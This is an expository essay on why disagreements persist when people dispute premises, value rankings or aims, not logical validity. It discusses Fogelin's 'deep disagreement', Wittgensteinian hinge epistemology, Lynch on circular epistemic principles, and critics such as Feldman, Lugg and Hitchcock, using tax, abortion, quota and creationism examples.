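# Why disagreements persist when people dispute axioms and goals rather than logical validity

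## Where a disagreement can lie when the logic is sound

Long disagreements often involve bad reasoning, but two people can also check each other's steps, find no mistakes, and still disagree. One may believe something the other doubts, weigh one good against another differently, or want something different from the conversation. Philosophers have worried about such disagreements since at least the Middle Ages, and probability theorists, psychologists and computer scientists now study them too. They give quite different accounts of why these disagreements last and whether reasons can end them.

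A starting point is a premise, a ranking of values or an aim that a person brings to a dispute and does not derive from anything else in it. In everyday talk, people loosely call starting points "axioms", after the statements mathematicians assume without proof.

### Valid and sound arguments

Here is a short argument about taxes:

- The government should do whatever would make society more equal.
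- Raising taxes would make society more equal.
- So the government should raise taxes.

This argument is valid, which means that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. A valid argument can still have false premises, as in this example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*: every toaster is made of gold, anything made of gold can travel in time, and therefore every toaster can travel in time. A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true, so the toaster argument is unsound. In ordinary speech, "sound logic" usually just means valid reasoning, and in that sense two opponents can both have sound logic. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so refuting a premise of the tax argument does not by itself show that taxes should stay where they are.

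Suppose two people read the tax argument and agree that it is valid. One accepts both premises and concludes that taxes should go up. The other is sure that taxes should not go up, so they reject a premise, most likely the first, that equality is the only thing a government should pursue. Neither has made a logical error. They agree that the two premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true, but they disagree about which of the three to reject.

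The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes the philosopher Hartry Field's view of what validity requires of a person. Roughly, someone who accepts an argument as valid ought not to believe its premises without believing its conclusion. That person can meet this requirement by accepting the conclusion or by giving up a premise. Harman (1984), who distinguished what follows from what from how people should revise their beliefs, noted that giving up a premise is sometimes right. The toaster argument is an easy case because any sensible reader would reject a premise before believing in time travel by toaster. With taxes, some people accept the conclusion and others reject a premise, presumably depending on how firmly they already believed the conclusion and each of the premises.

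### Four places where a dispute can lie

The opponent of higher taxes can make an argument of the same form for cutting taxes to promote enterprise. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) uses this debate to illustrate a formal model in which an argument's force depends on how its audience ranks values. In Bench-Capon's version, both sides accept that higher taxes would promote equality and lower taxes would promote enterprise, and both value equality and enterprise. They support opposite policies because one side values equality more and the other values enterprise more. Bench-Capon concludes that only choosing a preference can resolve the dispute.

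If the premises are as strong as "the government should do whatever would make society more equal", the two arguments cannot both be sound, because the government cannot both raise taxes and cut them. Hardly anyone who cares about both goods would accept so strong a premise about either. A more believable premise is that a gain in equality counts in favour of a policy, and likewise for a gain in enterprise. Both arguments can then be sound, but their conclusions are only that there is some reason to raise taxes and some reason to cut them. To decide what to do, a person must also judge how much of one good is worth giving up for the other.

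People who disagree about taxes may disagree about an inference, a premise, how to weigh values, or the aim of the discussion.

Someone who argues that a tax rise would make society more equal, and so would make everybody better off, has made a faulty inference, since incomes can become more equal while everyone gets poorer. Mistakes like this are usually the easiest to repair, because the parties can write out the steps and look for the gap. Many everyday arguments are harder to check this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), a growing number of scholars hold that most everyday reasoning is not deductive, and that its premises make the conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. Two people may then agree that some evidence supports a claim but disagree about how strongly.

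An opponent has more ways to dispute the premises. Bench-Capon describes a common pattern for arguments about what to do, in which someone argues for an action in the present circumstances because it would promote some good. An opponent can reply that the circumstances are not as described, perhaps because incomes are already fairly equal, or that the action would not have the promised effect, say because the rich would move their money abroad. An opponent can also reply that another action, incompatible with the tax rise, would promote the same good. Finally, an opponent can deny that equality is a good at all, which also disputes a premise, but one that tax records and migration figures would not settle. Bench-Capon sets this last possibility aside and assumes that everyone accepts all the values involved.

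In the tax example, the two sides disagree only about how to weigh values. Bench-Capon stipulates that they agree about the circumstances, the effects of taxes and which things are good. The example therefore illustrates a kind of dispute, but it doesn't show how often real opponents over taxes agree on what taxes do.

Finally, the parties may want different things from the discussion. People argue for "very different purposes", as Fogelin (2005) put it in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on argumentation describes several, including persuading others, improving one's own beliefs, and coordinating action or managing conflict. One of the two people might want to find out what a tax rise would do, while the other has to hold a party together until the budget vote. The first admits a doubt about her own side's figures and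 expects the other to do the same. The second takes it as a concession and presses the advantage. Even if they had the same beliefs and priorities, they could talk like this for a long time without getting any closer to agreement.

These places can overlap. A weighting, for example, can become a premise as soon as somebody writes down "equality matters more than enterprise". Distinguishing them is still useful in practice, because better data on capital flight might end an argument about the effects of a tax but would not settle a dispute between two people who already agree about those effects.

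### The hope of settling disputes by calculation

The most famous proposal for ending disputes by logic came from Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher and co-inventor of the calculus. Leibniz, in *The True Method*, a short text probably from 1677, asked why mathematicians agree so much more than other scholars do. His answer was that they can test their results cheaply, on paper, using symbols that stand for the things themselves. To check that 1,677 times 365 is 612,105, nobody needs to lay out 365 piles of stones. One quick test is "casting out nines". Add up the digits of each number, and go on adding until a single digit is left: 1,677 gives 3 and 365 gives 5. Multiply these to get 15, which gives 6. The digits of 612,105 also come down to 6, so the product passes. (A wrong answer can slip through this test, but a product that fails it is certainly wrong.)

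Leibniz wanted symbols that would do the same for every thought, so that people could soon settle disagreements in law, medicine or metaphysics with pen and ink. If anyone doubted a result, he would reply, "Let us calculate, sir". *The Logic of Leibniz* (Couturat, 2012) quotes a Latin version of the passage, in which two philosophers sit down at their abaci and call in a friend if they like. Couturat traces the ambition to Leibniz's impatience with the formal disputations of the universities. Leibniz liked to repeat a story in which the scholar Casaubon asked what people had concluded after centuries of disputations in a hall of the Sorbonne.

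Leibniz attributed much of the trouble to vague words and unnoticed slips, and thought a good notation would cure both. But he said the method could establish only what reasoning can draw from the information given, and some experience would always have to supply the foundation. Where the facts ran short, the calculation would show which conclusion was most probable and which further experiments to make. Couturat reports that Leibniz's writings on truth and definition also treat every deduction as relative to its premises. People who grant the premises can't choose what follows from them, but they can go back and change the premises.

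A perfect calculus could show the two sides of the tax debate what follows from putting equality first and what follows from putting enterprise first. They could agree on every line of the working and still hold the same opinions as before. Leibniz seems to have hoped for more, since he expected a secure metaphysics to produce a secure moral philosophy. That hope requires moral premises that everyone who thought carefully would accept, and a notation cannot supply those.

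The medieval schools had a maxim for the case in which such premises are missing: *contra principia negantem non est disputandum*, or "against one who denies the principles, there can be no debate". The theologian John Duns Scotus closed one of his arguments with a version of it around 1300, and in the seventeenth century the English jurist Edward Coke cited it to explain that a maxim of law is a proposition everyone must grant without proof. As an observation about debate, the saying is plausible, because people who share no principle have nothing by which to judge between their claims. But it can also be an excuse to stop listening. Scotus and Coke both used it to protect principles they thought nobody should question, and the philosopher of science Karl Popper later attacked it for implying that rational discussion of principles is impossible.

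Chaïm Perelman, a twentieth-century philosopher of law and rhetoric, wrote in a passage that Bench-Capon quotes that when people oppose each other over what to do, "it is not because they commit some error of logic or calculation". He thought they were arguing about which rule applies, which ends to consider, what meaning to give to values, and how to interpret the facts. This is surely too strong as a statement about all practical disputes. Fogelin, for example, thought people have an inborn tendency to muddle all but the simplest arguments. Perelman's claim is safer if it covers only the disagreements that remain after such errors are corrected.

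In his work on justice from the 1940s, Perelman came close to concluding that reason has no further part to play. He later recalled that no rational argument had then seemed to him capable of moving a person who ranked human aspirations differently. He did not ultimately draw that conclusion, and his later work turned to persuasion, often in the courts. Both parties to a lawsuit may have good arguments that appeal to different values. The judge still has to prefer one and give reasons that the parties, other judges and the public can assess. Perelman suggested that judges take guidance from the values that the legislature meant to protect. This helps in a courtroom, where the same legislature binds everyone, but two citizens arguing about what the tax law ought to be have no such authority to consult.

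### Why validity is cheap

Validity alone is not much of an achievement because, as Fogelin points out, it takes little effort to make an argument valid. The argument "taxes are lower than they were thirty years ago, so the government should raise them" is not valid, but it becomes valid if we add the premise "if taxes are lower than they were thirty years ago, the government should raise them". The same method works for any argument, by adding a premise of the form "if [all the stated premises], then [the conclusion]".

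Adding a premise can make an argument about taxes valid, but it teaches nobody anything about taxes. A critic who objected to the step from the old premise to the conclusion will object to the new premise for the same reasons. The dispute has moved from the inference to a premise, but it is no smaller. A valid argument therefore gives little reason to expect agreement, since any position can have one, even an absurd one.

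Fogelin calls this sort of repair "mere hand waving", but he approves of a more demanding version, in which the parties look for the general principle that made the original argument seem convincing. The example might rest on a belief that taxes should never fall below their past level. Once stated, that principle looks doubtful even to many people who favour a tax rise, and they may drop or amend it. Fogelin also warns against pushing the search too far. Most of the principles people live by hold only in most cases, so someone who insists on premises without exceptions will reject nearly every ordinary argument and lose the ability to tell good ones from bad.

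If a doubtful step can always become a premise, why does anyone need rules of inference as well? Lewis Carroll's comic dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is about this question. Achilles starts with two premises from Euclid, (A) that things equal to the same are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same. The conclusion (Z) is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to accept that statement too, and he accepts it as C, but then asks why he must accept Z, given A, B and C. Achilles needs another such premise, and after that another. When the narrator returns months later, Achilles' notebook holds about a thousand of them, and the Tortoise has still not accepted Z.

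Carroll does not state a moral, but the usual one is that accepting a rule means being ready to move from premises to a conclusion, and no number of extra premises can replace that readiness. Fogelin remarks in passing that his added premise escapes the regress because one can stop once the argument is valid. That is true for anyone who already reasons by the rule, but not for the Tortoise, who does not reason by it.

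Some disputes are about the rules of logic themselves. Intuitionist logicians do not infer "A is true" from "it is not the case that A is not true", though classical logicians do. Such disputes are a separate subject with their own difficulty, since each side may judge validity by rules the other rejects. Carroll's dialogue also mentions another reader of Euclid, who grants that Z follows from A and B but does not accept A and B. Achilles advises that reader to give up geometry for football, but people who argue about taxes, justice or religion are ordinarily in the same position. They would accept the conclusion if they accepted the premises.

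## The view that argument fails without a shared framework

When someone rejects a premise, the natural next step is to offer a reason for it, but that reason is another premise, and it helps only if the other person accepts it. So an argument can make progress only if the two people already agree about something. Fogelin built his 1985 paper on this observation and concluded that in some disagreements the parties share so little common ground that they cannot really argue at all.

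### What ordinary arguments rely on

Fogelin begins with two people out shopping. One explains his route by saying that he wants to pick up the fish last. The other wants to leave the supermarket until last so that the ice cream won't melt. The first objects that the traffic that way is horrible at this time of day, but the other reminds him that it is Saturday, which answers the objection. Each remark works as a reason only because both people know the local roads, like their ice cream frozen and want their fish fresh, none of which they need to mention.

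Fogelin calls an exchange "normal" when the parties broadly share beliefs and preferences and agree on how to settle their differences. Two baseball fans who disagree about which player hit more triples last year can look it up, and a fan can sometimes show that the record book is mistaken. But if one of them asked why anybody should trust record books at all, the other would hardly know how to answer.

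Even criticisms such as "pig-headed" and "biased" depend on a shared framework. Someone called pig-headed is accused of ignoring reasons whose force he would recognise if he had less at stake, and someone called biased is accused of suppressing facts that count against his side. Both charges appeal to standards that the accused person shares.

To argue is to give someone grounds that ought to compel them. Grounds can do this only if the other person accepts them and agrees that they support the conclusion, which requires shared background commitments. Argument becomes impossible to the extent that these are missing. Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash of framework propositions, the commitments that each side's reasoning takes for granted. He holds that argument cannot resolve such a disagreement because the conditions for arguing are absent.

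This claim goes further than saying that some arguments never end. If a stubborn fan refuses to open the record book, the argument fails, but an impartial onlooker can still see who is at fault. In a deep disagreement, there may be no one at fault. Fogelin writes that the parties may be "unbiased, free of prejudice, consistent, coherent, precise and rigorous" and still disagree profoundly. They can go on using words like "proves" and "therefore", but these words depend on a shared background that does not exist. Fogelin does not say that such disagreements are common, and he warns that a dispute can be heated without being deep.

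Fogelin's reasoning has a gap. His premise concerns how much background people share, which is a matter of degree, but when he asks what rational procedures could resolve a deep disagreement, he answers "NONE". To support that answer, he needs cases in which the parties lack exactly the common ground they would need, and he offers two.

### Abortion and quotas

People on opposite sides of the abortion debate can disagree about the moral status of the fetus even when they agree about when its heartbeat begins, when brain waves first appear and when it could survive outside the womb. They may also agree that human life is sacred. None of this settles their disagreement, because biology does not determine who counts morally, and a principle such as "never kill an innocent person" applies only to those who already count as persons.

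Fogelin recommends searching for underlying principles in ordinary arguments, but he thinks that bringing them into the open fails when the two sides lack a shared framework. In his example, one side says that an immortal soul enters the fertilised egg at conception or very soon after. Asked why anyone should believe this, they refer to a wider religious tradition, grounded in revelation and sustained by faith. Their opponent, who wanted a single premise to examine, now faces a whole system of beliefs that support one another, along with models to follow and habits of acting and thinking. Fogelin calls this a "form of life", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. The search fails, in his view, because the rest of the system supports the disputed principle.

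He is wary of the phrase, though, and adds that each person takes part in many forms of life, some of them largely unrelated. Someone who thinks conserving natural resources is impious because the Second Coming is near may still be an expert on short-term leases. Two people can therefore be in deep disagreement about one subject and argue normally about most others.

The other case is the dispute over affirmative action quotas, which reserve places for members of groups that have suffered discrimination. The argument against them is that they are unfair to individuals. Some people who benefit have never suffered from prejudice, while others who have suffered get nothing because they belong to the wrong group. Likewise, quotas burden some people who gained nothing from past discrimination and spare others who did gain. A defender of quotas can grant all of this and reply that black people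 suffered prejudice because they were black, at the hands of a white majority, so one group has a claim for redress against another.

The two sides could agree on all the history and statistics and still differ over whether groups, as well as individuals, can have moral claims. Fogelin admits that he does not see how to settle this.

The case looks less hopeless in light of a remark in his own notes that, in his experience, everyone feels some force in the argument from individual rights, while many people feel little in the argument from group claims. If that is right, a defender of quotas has to explain why the group's claim outweighs an unfairness she admits. Both sides can take part in that argument, even if they never settle it. *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement* (Melchior, 2024) similarly objects that the opponents in both examples can plausibly appeal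 to more fundamental moral principles that they share. The two cases show that a moral dispute can outlast agreement on the facts, but it is much less clear that they show argument to be impossible.

### Hinges

Fogelin attributes his thesis to Wittgenstein and relies on two groups of numbered remarks in *On Certainty*, which collects Wittgenstein's last notebooks. According to remark 341, people can ask questions and raise doubts only because they exempt some propositions from doubt, which are like the hinges on which those questions and doubts turn. Remark 342 applies this to science, whose logic requires investigators to leave certain things undoubted in practice. A chemist who repeats an experiment, for example, doubts the earlier result but not that the laboratory existed yesterday. Remark 343, which Fogelin does not quote, adds that a door can turn only while its hinges stay in place.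 In remark 344, Wittgenstein says that his life consists in being content to accept many things.

In remarks 608 to 612, Wittgenstein imagines meeting people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. He asks whether, in calling them wrong, we are only using our own practice as a base from which to attack theirs. When two irreconcilable principles meet, he writes, each man declares the other "a fool and heretic". He would give the other man reasons, but he wonders how far they would go. "At the end of reasons comes persuasion", he writes, giving the example of missionaries converting natives.

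Fogelin does not think this excuses people from giving reasons. People in a normal argument, unlike those who merely persuade, claim to be appealing to common ground, and others can hold them to that claim. But his thesis goes further than the remarks he quotes. Several of those remarks are questions, and if persuasion comes at the end of reasons, people must give reasons before it. In *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, Godden even finds in Wittgenstein's examples a "rational persuasion" that can resolve deep disagreements.

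Later philosophers turned the hinge metaphor into a theory. In Pritchard's (2021) version, set out in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, a hinge commitment has four main features. A person is as certain of it as of anything else. It is not optional, so nobody can treat it as a hypothesis. It usually goes unspoken and shows in how the person acts. Reasons do not change it, at least not directly.

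The standard example is the commitment that one has hands. Looking at them would not ordinarily give a person better grounds for believing it, because he is no more certain of his eyesight than of his hands. But a patient who wakes in hospital after a serious car accident might sensibly look. The same proposition can therefore be a hinge in one situation and an ordinary belief, open to evidence, in another.

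Pritchard thinks that someone who grows up in a religious community may be committed to God's existence in much the same way that almost everyone is committed to having hands, and that a strongly conservative or left-wing upbringing can produce political hinges. Each side would then judge new claims by its own hinges, and neither could test the other's hinges by a standard that both accept. Pritchard still thinks there is an indirect route to agreement, because he thinks people who can understand each other at all must share many hinges.

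Johnson (2025), in *Belief beyond reason*, is more willing to accept this view. On Johnson's account, any proposition can be a hinge if a person is maximally certain of it and it shapes how they deal with evidence. An evangelical Protestant, for example, may hold as a hinge that the Bible is the word of God. This commitment rules out some hypotheses from the start, such as that the Bible might be a fallible guide, and allows a reading of the Bible to settle questions that other people would leave open.

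Johnson argues that reasons cannot dislodge such a commitment because something can give a person grounds to believe or doubt a claim only if the person is already more certain of it than of the claim. It would be odd, for instance, to become very sure that it will rain tomorrow because a neighbour whose forecasts are usually wrong says so. Nobody can be more certain of anything than of a belief they hold with maximal certainty, so by this principle nothing can directly give them grounds to doubt that belief, even if it is false and the evidence against it is true.

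Two people with conflicting hinges may then each be justified by their own standards, and Johnson holds that there is no neutral standpoint from which to compare those standards. This makes the theory a form of relativism, but Johnson denies that it makes all standards equally good, because judging them equal would also require a neutral standpoint. A critic can therefore still criticise a racist's hinges, but only from the critic's own perspective.

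The theory applies only to beliefs that are "maximally certain". A person who is merely very sure of something can still get grounds for doubting it from anything she is surer of. Few people are as certain of their views on quotas as they are of having hands, and many religious believers have doubts. Even if Johnson is right about hinges, the theory probably covers only a small share of the disputes that look hopeless to outsiders.

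### Principles that people can defend only in a circle

According to the main rival to the hinge theory, the clash is over the methods people use to find things out. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Michael Lynch, quoted in *The Fundamental Model of Deep Disagreements* (Lavorerio, 2021). Abel tells Cain that the Earth is 7,000 years old. Cain replies that a far older Earth best explains the fossil record. Abel concedes that inference from fossils can work sometimes, but says that the Holy Book is a better guide to such remote times and outweighs any evidence against it. Cain does not think the book is a reliable source on such matters.

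Each of them is relying on what Lynch calls a fundamental epistemic principle. This is a principle to the effect that some basic source of belief is reliable, which nobody can show to be true without using that source. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, illustrate the difficulty with sense perception. Suppose that I want to show that my senses are reliable, and I argue from their track record:

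- On many past occasions my senses indicated that something was the case.
- On those occasions it was the case.
- So my senses were accurate on those occasions.
- So my senses are generally reliable.

The argument is not circular in the crudest way, because its conclusion is not among its premises. But I can know the second premise only by looking, listening or touching, so I have to trust my senses in order to show that I can trust them.

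Cain has the same problem if he says that rocks and fossils have been a good guide to the distant past before. To know that the earlier results were correct, he must know what happened in the distant past, and he learns that from other rocks and fossils. Abel can likewise say that the Holy Book has always been right about the distant past, but he learned what happened then from the book. Cain's circular argument is arguably better, because he can compare several dating methods that might have contradicted one another, and their agreement would be some evidence that they are accurate. But Abel will be impressed by the agreement only if he already accepts that physical traces outrank scripture on this question, which is what he and Cain are arguing about.

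Lynch and Silva define giving a reason so that Cain gives Abel one only if Abel, reasoning consistently from his own principles, would recognise it as a reason. A circular defence fails this condition once Abel has challenged the principle it relies on. Lynch and Silva conclude that, if this reasoning is right, people cannot defend their fundamental principles to those who challenge them.

Cain may still be justified in believing what he does. William Alston, whose work Lynch and Silva discuss, held that a person can be justified in trusting her senses. He thought she can even use a circular argument to justify her belief that they are reliable, although the argument would not help anyone who doubted that belief. Lynch and Silva think disagreement makes this position harder to maintain. They imagine Susan, who sees a lake and believes it is there, and Sally, who has the same experience but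 always concludes that she is in a computer simulation and there is no lake. Sally acts as if the lake were real, so she gets by. Susan can defend her way of forming beliefs by its track record, but she realises that Sally could do the same. Nobody could fairly blame Susan if she then became less confident. Lynch and Silva take this as a reason to doubt that circular arguments can justify their conclusions in such a dispute.

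Lynch's account lets people in a deep disagreement share more than Fogelin's does. Melchior quotes Lynch's four conditions for such a disagreement: the parties share a goal in inquiry, they favour methods that can produce incompatible beliefs, they accept no further principle that would settle the matter, and they can justify their own principles only in a circle. Cain and Abel could meet all four while agreeing about almost everything else, which makes it easier to believe that real people are in their position. But the account does not obviously apply to Fogelin's own cases, since people who disagree about quotas may agree completely about how to find things out.

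### Whether deep disagreement is one thing

Once philosophers had two theories that fit different examples, they began to ask what a theory of deep disagreement should explain. In *What is Deep Disagreement?*, Ranalli (2018) proposes some tests for such a theory, starting from a dispute between Henry, a young-Earth creationist, and his atheist neighbour Richard. Their dispute is unlike one about whether a restaurant bill comes to $20 or $22, which usually ends when one person shows the other the bill.

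According to Ranalli, a good theory of deep disagreement must allow that Henry and Richard really disagree and that they take themselves to be giving reasons. It must explain why their disagreement persists and why it spreads to other questions, such as whether God exists and whether fossils are evidence. It should also identify what they disagree about and what attitude they take to it. Ranalli does not require that the disagreement be impossible to resolve, because philosophers should have to argue for that. This counts against Lynch's third condition, which makes deep disagreements irresolvable by definition.

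Neither theory passes every test. The hinge theory explains well why disagreements spread, since so much else depends on a hinge. But if reasons can neither support nor undermine hinges, it is puzzling that Henry and Richard are so convinced they are offering each other evidence. Some hinge theorists also hold that hinges are rules, which are neither true nor false, and then it is hard to see what the two men disagree about. The theory of fundamental principles avoids these problems but is too narrow, because two people may both rely on moral intuition and still disagree about whether persons have moral status. Ranalli and Lagewaard (2022) have since added a hybrid account in *Deep Disagreement (Part 1)* and explore the idea that some deep disagreements are deeper than others.

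Lavorerio asks instead whether the theories fit the way people argue. The test case is a 2014 debate at the Creation Museum in Kentucky between Ken Ham, a creationist author, and Bill Nye, a science communicator. Nye mostly presented the evidence for evolution, and Ham responded with his own interpretations of it. If they disagreed because they relied on rival sources, one would expect Nye to have concentrated on discrediting the Bible and Ham to have dismissed any evidence that contradicted it. Lavorerio thinks Ham would even agree that the fossil record is the best guide to the distant past, and would deny only that it supports an old Earth.

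The dispute over intelligent design is similar. Michael Behe argues that some biological systems could not have evolved step by step, because they stop working if any one part is missing. He and his critics both appeal to biological evidence and ask what best explains it.

This is a useful corrective to invented characters like Cain and Abel, but a public debate is limited evidence of why people believe what they do. A speaker who wants to win over an audience will choose reasons the audience accepts, whatever his own reasons are. The debate suggests that Ham and Nye had enough in common to argue, which counts against the strong claim that the conditions for argument are absent in such cases. It does not show whether Ham would change his mind if he lost the argument about fossils.

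Melchior concludes that philosophers should stop using the term "deep disagreement". Fogelin introduced it as a technical term, so philosophers cannot test definitions of it against an ordinary meaning, as they do with "knowledge" or "truth". Some writers use it for disputes that are very hard to resolve and others for disputes about profound questions. Melchior would prefer philosophers to study disagreements about hinges, disagreements about epistemic principles and rationally irresolvable disagreements under separate names.

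A 2025 reply in the same journal denied that the term is purely technical. A Google Books search found more than 6,500 uses of the phrase from before 1985, and in ordinary use it typically describes disputes that are heated, persistent, polarised and about something important. On this view, the philosophers' definitions are hypotheses about what causes such disputes. They need not compete, because different disputes can have different causes, just as different cases of hearing loss can.

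A count of uses does not show that everyone meant the same thing, but the comparison with hearing loss is helpful either way. One dispute may come from conflicting hinges, another from rival methods, and another from different understandings of a concept. Others may have no such source. The quarrel between astronomers and people who believe the Earth is flat looks like a deep disagreement, but it may be due simply to bias and incompetence on one side. If so, it is not deep in Fogelin's sense, however long it lasts.

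## The view that reason can still settle such disputes

Most of Fogelin's critics accept that people clash over framework propositions but reject his conclusion that no rational procedure can resolve such a clash. Some argue that a person's evidence always supports some attitude, even if only suspended judgment. Others argue that two people who can disagree at all must share enough to start reasoning together.

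### Suspending judgment

In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, Feldman (2005) says that a rational resolution is available if some arguments and evidence ought to end the disagreement once both people have heard them. Whether the two would actually agree is not the test, because a pig-headed person might hold out against a conclusive argument, and some people give in when they shouldn't.

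A disagreement can also end without either side winning. Suppose two baseball fans disagree about which team won the 1955 World Series. One finds his answer in a trusted encyclopedia, and the other finds hers in an equally good source. Until they have reason to think one of the sources is mistaken, both should suspend judgment. It doesn't matter that he read his source first or that he has money on the answer. Once both suspend judgment, their disagreement is resolved because they no longer hold different attitudes, but they still haven't settled which team won.

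Feldman thinks the dispute over quotas works the same way. If it depends on whether groups have moral standing, the two sides can examine what follows from the claim that groups have it, compare that claim with similar ones and consider objections. Their evidence, understood broadly enough to include whatever Fogelin meant by a "form of life", must support the claim, count against it or be neutral. If it is neutral, both sides should suspend judgment.

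A defender of Fogelin might say that one side has evidence it cannot share, such as a religious experience. Feldman answers that a person can at least report having such evidence, and that the report gives the listener evidence of much the same strength. This answer seems hasty, because a listener who doubts that religious experiences reveal anything will give the report little weight.

An example in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) makes it hard to accept another defence, that the same evidence can make more than one conclusion reasonable. Two doctors study the same patient and records, and only two theories could explain the symptoms. One is more impressed by the simplicity of theory A and gives it a probability of 65%. The other is more impressed by how well theory B fits the data and gives A only 35%. The treatment that A calls for is excruciatingly painful. It would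 be wrong for the first doctor to prescribe it while admitting that the colleague's estimate has just as much rational support.

Feldman rejects the view that framework propositions are beyond rational assessment, replying that people do change their minds about group rights after hearing arguments. And if rival frameworks were equally legitimate, anyone who saw this would not be justified in believing that their own was correct. This reply is less effective against Pritchard's hinges, which people cannot treat as optional even if they want to, but few people hold their views about group rights in that way.

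The most serious objection is that Feldman has answered an easier question than the one Fogelin asked. Henderson (2020) makes this objection in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, using the philosopher Isaac Levi's distinction between the consensus people have when they begin an inquiry and the consensus they reach by inquiring. Suppose one person is certain that a claim is true and another is certain that it is false. To investigate together, each first stops treating their own view as settled, a step Levi calls contraction. On this question, they now agree only that the claim is either true or false. By Feldman's standard they have already resolved their disagreement, although neither has offered the other an argument.

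Henderson calls an argument productive if it increases the relevant common ground between the parties, and thinks Fogelin was asking whether argument can be productive in deep disagreements. "Rational resolution" has two senses. In the weak sense, a dispute has a rational resolution if there is an attitude that each person rationally ought to take, which may be suspended judgment. In the strong sense, it has one only if the parties can reach agreement on the matter itself through reasons.

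Feldman argues for the weak sense and acknowledges its limits. Governments have to adopt policies, so two legislators who have both suspended judgment about group rights still have to vote on quotas. He thinks they have made a kind of progress if they discover that their earlier views rested on a poorly supported principle. That seems right, and they might also become more willing to compromise, but it doesn't show that they could reason their way to a shared view. Henderson notes that Feldman elsewhere criticised a columnist for arguing against gay marriage from premises that many readers rejected. So Feldman seems to agree that good arguments need common ground where possible, but he never shows that people in deep disagreements have it.

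### Whether common ground runs out

Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, points out that people on both sides of the abortion and quota debates do argue, sometimes very well. He thinks shared views are more often the result of argument than its starting point, so it is a mistake to picture the two sides retreating to neutral ground and reasoning from there. As they argue, people bring out hidden strengths in their own position and weaknesses in the other, and sometimes they find faults in their own beliefs.

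Lugg doesn't see how to settle the dispute over quotas at present, but he thinks people may be able to later. They might find arguments that don't depend on group rights, perhaps about whether quotas reduce prejudice against individuals. Or they might negotiate a policy that both sides can accept. Such a compromise would be valuable, but people can reach one without agreeing about whether groups have moral claims.

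Turner and Wright (2005), in *Revisiting Deep Disagreement*, reply that whether reason can settle a dispute depends on how much people share at the start. In one of their examples, students find their professor's office empty, see a steaming cup of coffee on her desk, and conclude that she will soon be back. This argument takes one sentence because the students already know how fast coffee cools and that cups don't appear on desks by themselves. Someone without such knowledge would need an education, which no extra premise could replace. Similarly, most educated people can accept on authority the argument from molecular biology and fossils that all living things share an ancestor, but they would need serious study to judge it for themselves.

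Turner and Wright grant that debates about stadiums or light rail often produce a new shared understanding. When people share too little, though, they have to change their background, and Turner and Wright think it is misleading to call that process argument. They also distinguish the claim that argument cannot resolve a dispute from the claim that nothing rational can, which narrows their disagreement with Lugg somewhat. Someone who changes her mind about evolution after three years of studying biology has surely done so rationally, whether or not any single argument persuaded her.

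Others disagree about what background people must share to argue. Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, holds that they need shared procedures and skills of arguing, but not shared beliefs about the topic. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agrees with Fogelin that some disagreements cannot be resolved rationally, and adds that such disagreements may concern a single proposition.

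Hitchcock's complaint in *Deep disagreement as intellectual colonialism* (2020) is more personal. He was in the audience when Fogelin presented his paper in 1983, and he then thought abortion was wrong because the unborn child becomes a person at some stage of development. He believed in the same human rights as everyone else in the room and knew the same basic embryology. Fogelin's talk of immortal souls and revelation struck him as a caricature, and he resented being treated as someone with whom argument was impossible.

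Hitchcock's main argument comes from a health care ethics consultant named Adams, whose job is to help families and hospitals agree. Adams describes a husband and parents who disagree about whether to withdraw artificial feeding from a young woman in a vegetative or minimally conscious state. However stark their disagreement, they don't know that it is deep, because they may still find something more fundamental they agree on. Hitchcock thinks the same is true of everyone. In his view, nobody ever knows that further argument would fail, so nobody is ever justified in giving up on reasons and turning to other means of persuasion.

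He applies this to Wittgenstein's example of people who consult an oracle. Before calling them wrong, one could ask them what limits the oracle's authority has, which experiences led them to trust it, and what it says about physics. If the question is what temperature water boils at, one could propose putting a thermometer in the water, with the oracle's approval if necessary.

If nobody can be sure that common ground has run out, that is a good reason to keep talking, especially since people are likely to overestimate how unreasonable their opponents are. But it doesn't mean there is more common ground to find, and Hitchcock admits that some disputes will stay unresolved however well people argue.

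Aikin and Talisse, in *Deep Disagreements*, make the stronger claim that every real disagreement is resolvable, at least in principle, because people must agree about a good deal in order to disagree at all. Suppose one person says that birds fly and another says that they don't. If they also differed about what flying is and which animals are birds, they would be talking past each other.

Aikin and Talisse test this on the "neo-reactionaries", far-right writers who reject liberal democracy and hold that universities and the press keep everyone else under an illusion. These writers offer readers a "red pill", like the one that wakes the hero of *The Matrix*. Both they and their liberal opponents distinguish appearance from reality and want not to be duped. Aikin and Talisse argue from these shared premises that if an illusion could be so complete, the neo-reactionaries might be under one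 too, so the charge of brainwashing gives neither side an advantage. They acknowledge that this ends in stalemate. The argument removes a bad reason for ignoring the other side but does not settle the dispute about democracy.

People can share enough to contradict each other but too little to settle their dispute. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) describes Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They also disagree about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. We can suppose that they agree about arithmetic, etiquette and films. They share a language and a world, and they understand each other perfectly well, but their agreement on these other subjects gives them no premise for or against abortion.

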